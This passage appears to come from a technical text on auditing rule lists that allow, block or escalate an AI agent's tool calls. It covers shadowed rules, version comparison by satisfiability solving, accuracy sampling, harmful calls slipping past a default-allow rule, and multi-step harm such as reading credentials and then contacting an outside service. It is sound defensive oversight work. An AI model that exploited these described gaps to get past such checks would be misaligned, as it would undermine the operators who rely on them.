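Participants rated AutoSpec higher in 101 of 120 comparisons and equal in the other 19. The ratings differed most on making changes. Participants could suggest a precise edit to a rule but doubted that changing a prompt would fix one mistake without causing others.

These ratings are opinions about readability, whereas the study with 47 students tested understanding. The ratings do not show whether the participants' edits would have worked or whether participants would have noticed a wrong rule.

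### Checking a list before and after a change

An auditor can find rules that never fire without waiting for the logs. A rule can fire only if it captures at least one possible input. Whether such an input exists is a satisfiability problem, the same kind of problem that makes a list's verdicts hard to explain. Take a list for an agent that manages files:

1. If the call affects files outside the project folder, block it.
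2. If it deletes files and the user has approved it, allow it.
3. If it deletes files and the user has not approved it, ask the user.
4. If it deletes more than 100 files, block it.
5. Otherwise, allow it.

Rule 4 never fires, because rule 2 catches every file deletion that has approval and rule 3 catches every one that doesn't. The agent can therefore delete thousands of files after one careless click. Moving rule 4 above rule 2 fixes this. A check that compares rules only in pairs would miss the error, because no single earlier rule covers rule 4, but a satisfiability solver would find it.

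The auditor can also find every kind of input whose verdict changes between two versions. Suppose someone moves MetaPermit's rule 7 to the top so that the program allows low-risk calls sooner. Six of the 96 combinations then change from "deny" to "allow". In four of them, the request is incomprehensible, and in the other two, the tool does not serve the request. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are about a million combinations, and a program can still try them all. For longer lists, a solver can search for an input that gets different verdicts from the two versions. The solver's input must specify which conditions exclude each other, or it may report cases that cannot occur, such as an amount that is both below $500 and above $1,000.

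This comparison shows which verdicts could change but not how often they would. To measure how often, the operator can run both versions on stored calls. If a model evaluates the conditions, the operator should reuse its stored answers, as RouteBR does. Otherwise, some differences may arise because the model's answer to the same question changed between runs.

Finally, the auditor can check how often each rule fires correctly. If people review 200 randomly chosen firings of a rule and find 190 correct, the estimated accuracy of its firings is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. That may be good enough for a rule that sends calls to a person, but a rule that blocks thousands of calls a day may need a larger sample. For a rule that has fired only ten times, all correctly, the lower end of the interval is about 72%.

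If someone changes the rules above a rule, for example by adding an exception, the rule may capture different inputs and its old record may no longer describe it. The operator should therefore store the list's version with every verdict and start a new record for any rule whose captured inputs change.

### Harm that no rule matches

Reviewing the cases where a rule fired shows how often the rule was right, but doesn't reveal the harmful actions that no blocking rule catches. In a list that allows by default, the last rule allows those actions along with nearly all the harmless ones.

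Suppose an agent makes a million calls, 1,000 of them harmful, and the blocking rules catch 900 of the harmful ones. The default rule then allows the other 100, along with almost a million harmless calls. The default rule looks almost perfectly accurate because only about 1 in 10,000 of the calls it allows is harmful. A random sample of 200 allowed calls would have a 2% chance of including a harmful one, and an auditor would need to review about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

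A company can search for harmful calls more efficiently by having a guard model score the calls that the default rule allows and sending the highest-scoring ones to reviewers. This can reveal gaps in the rules, but it finds only harm that the guard model rates as suspicious, so reviewing some calls at random is still worthwhile.

For agents with few tools, the default can be to block a call or ask a person. The company then has to describe what is permitted, and a new tool or an unexpected call does not run until someone has considered it. This default causes more interruptions, and harmful calls can still run if they match an "allow" rule that is too broad, so auditors have to sample the calls those rules allow as well.

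Harm can also arise from a series of calls that are each harmless alone. Ma, Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads login details and then contacts an outside service, which may be theft even though either step can be routine. If each rule applies to only one call, every entry in the record can be correct even though the agent has caused harm. To find such cases, rules need conditions that include earlier actions, and auditors have to review whole traces.

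As with rules over words, publishing the full list would also inform an adversary.
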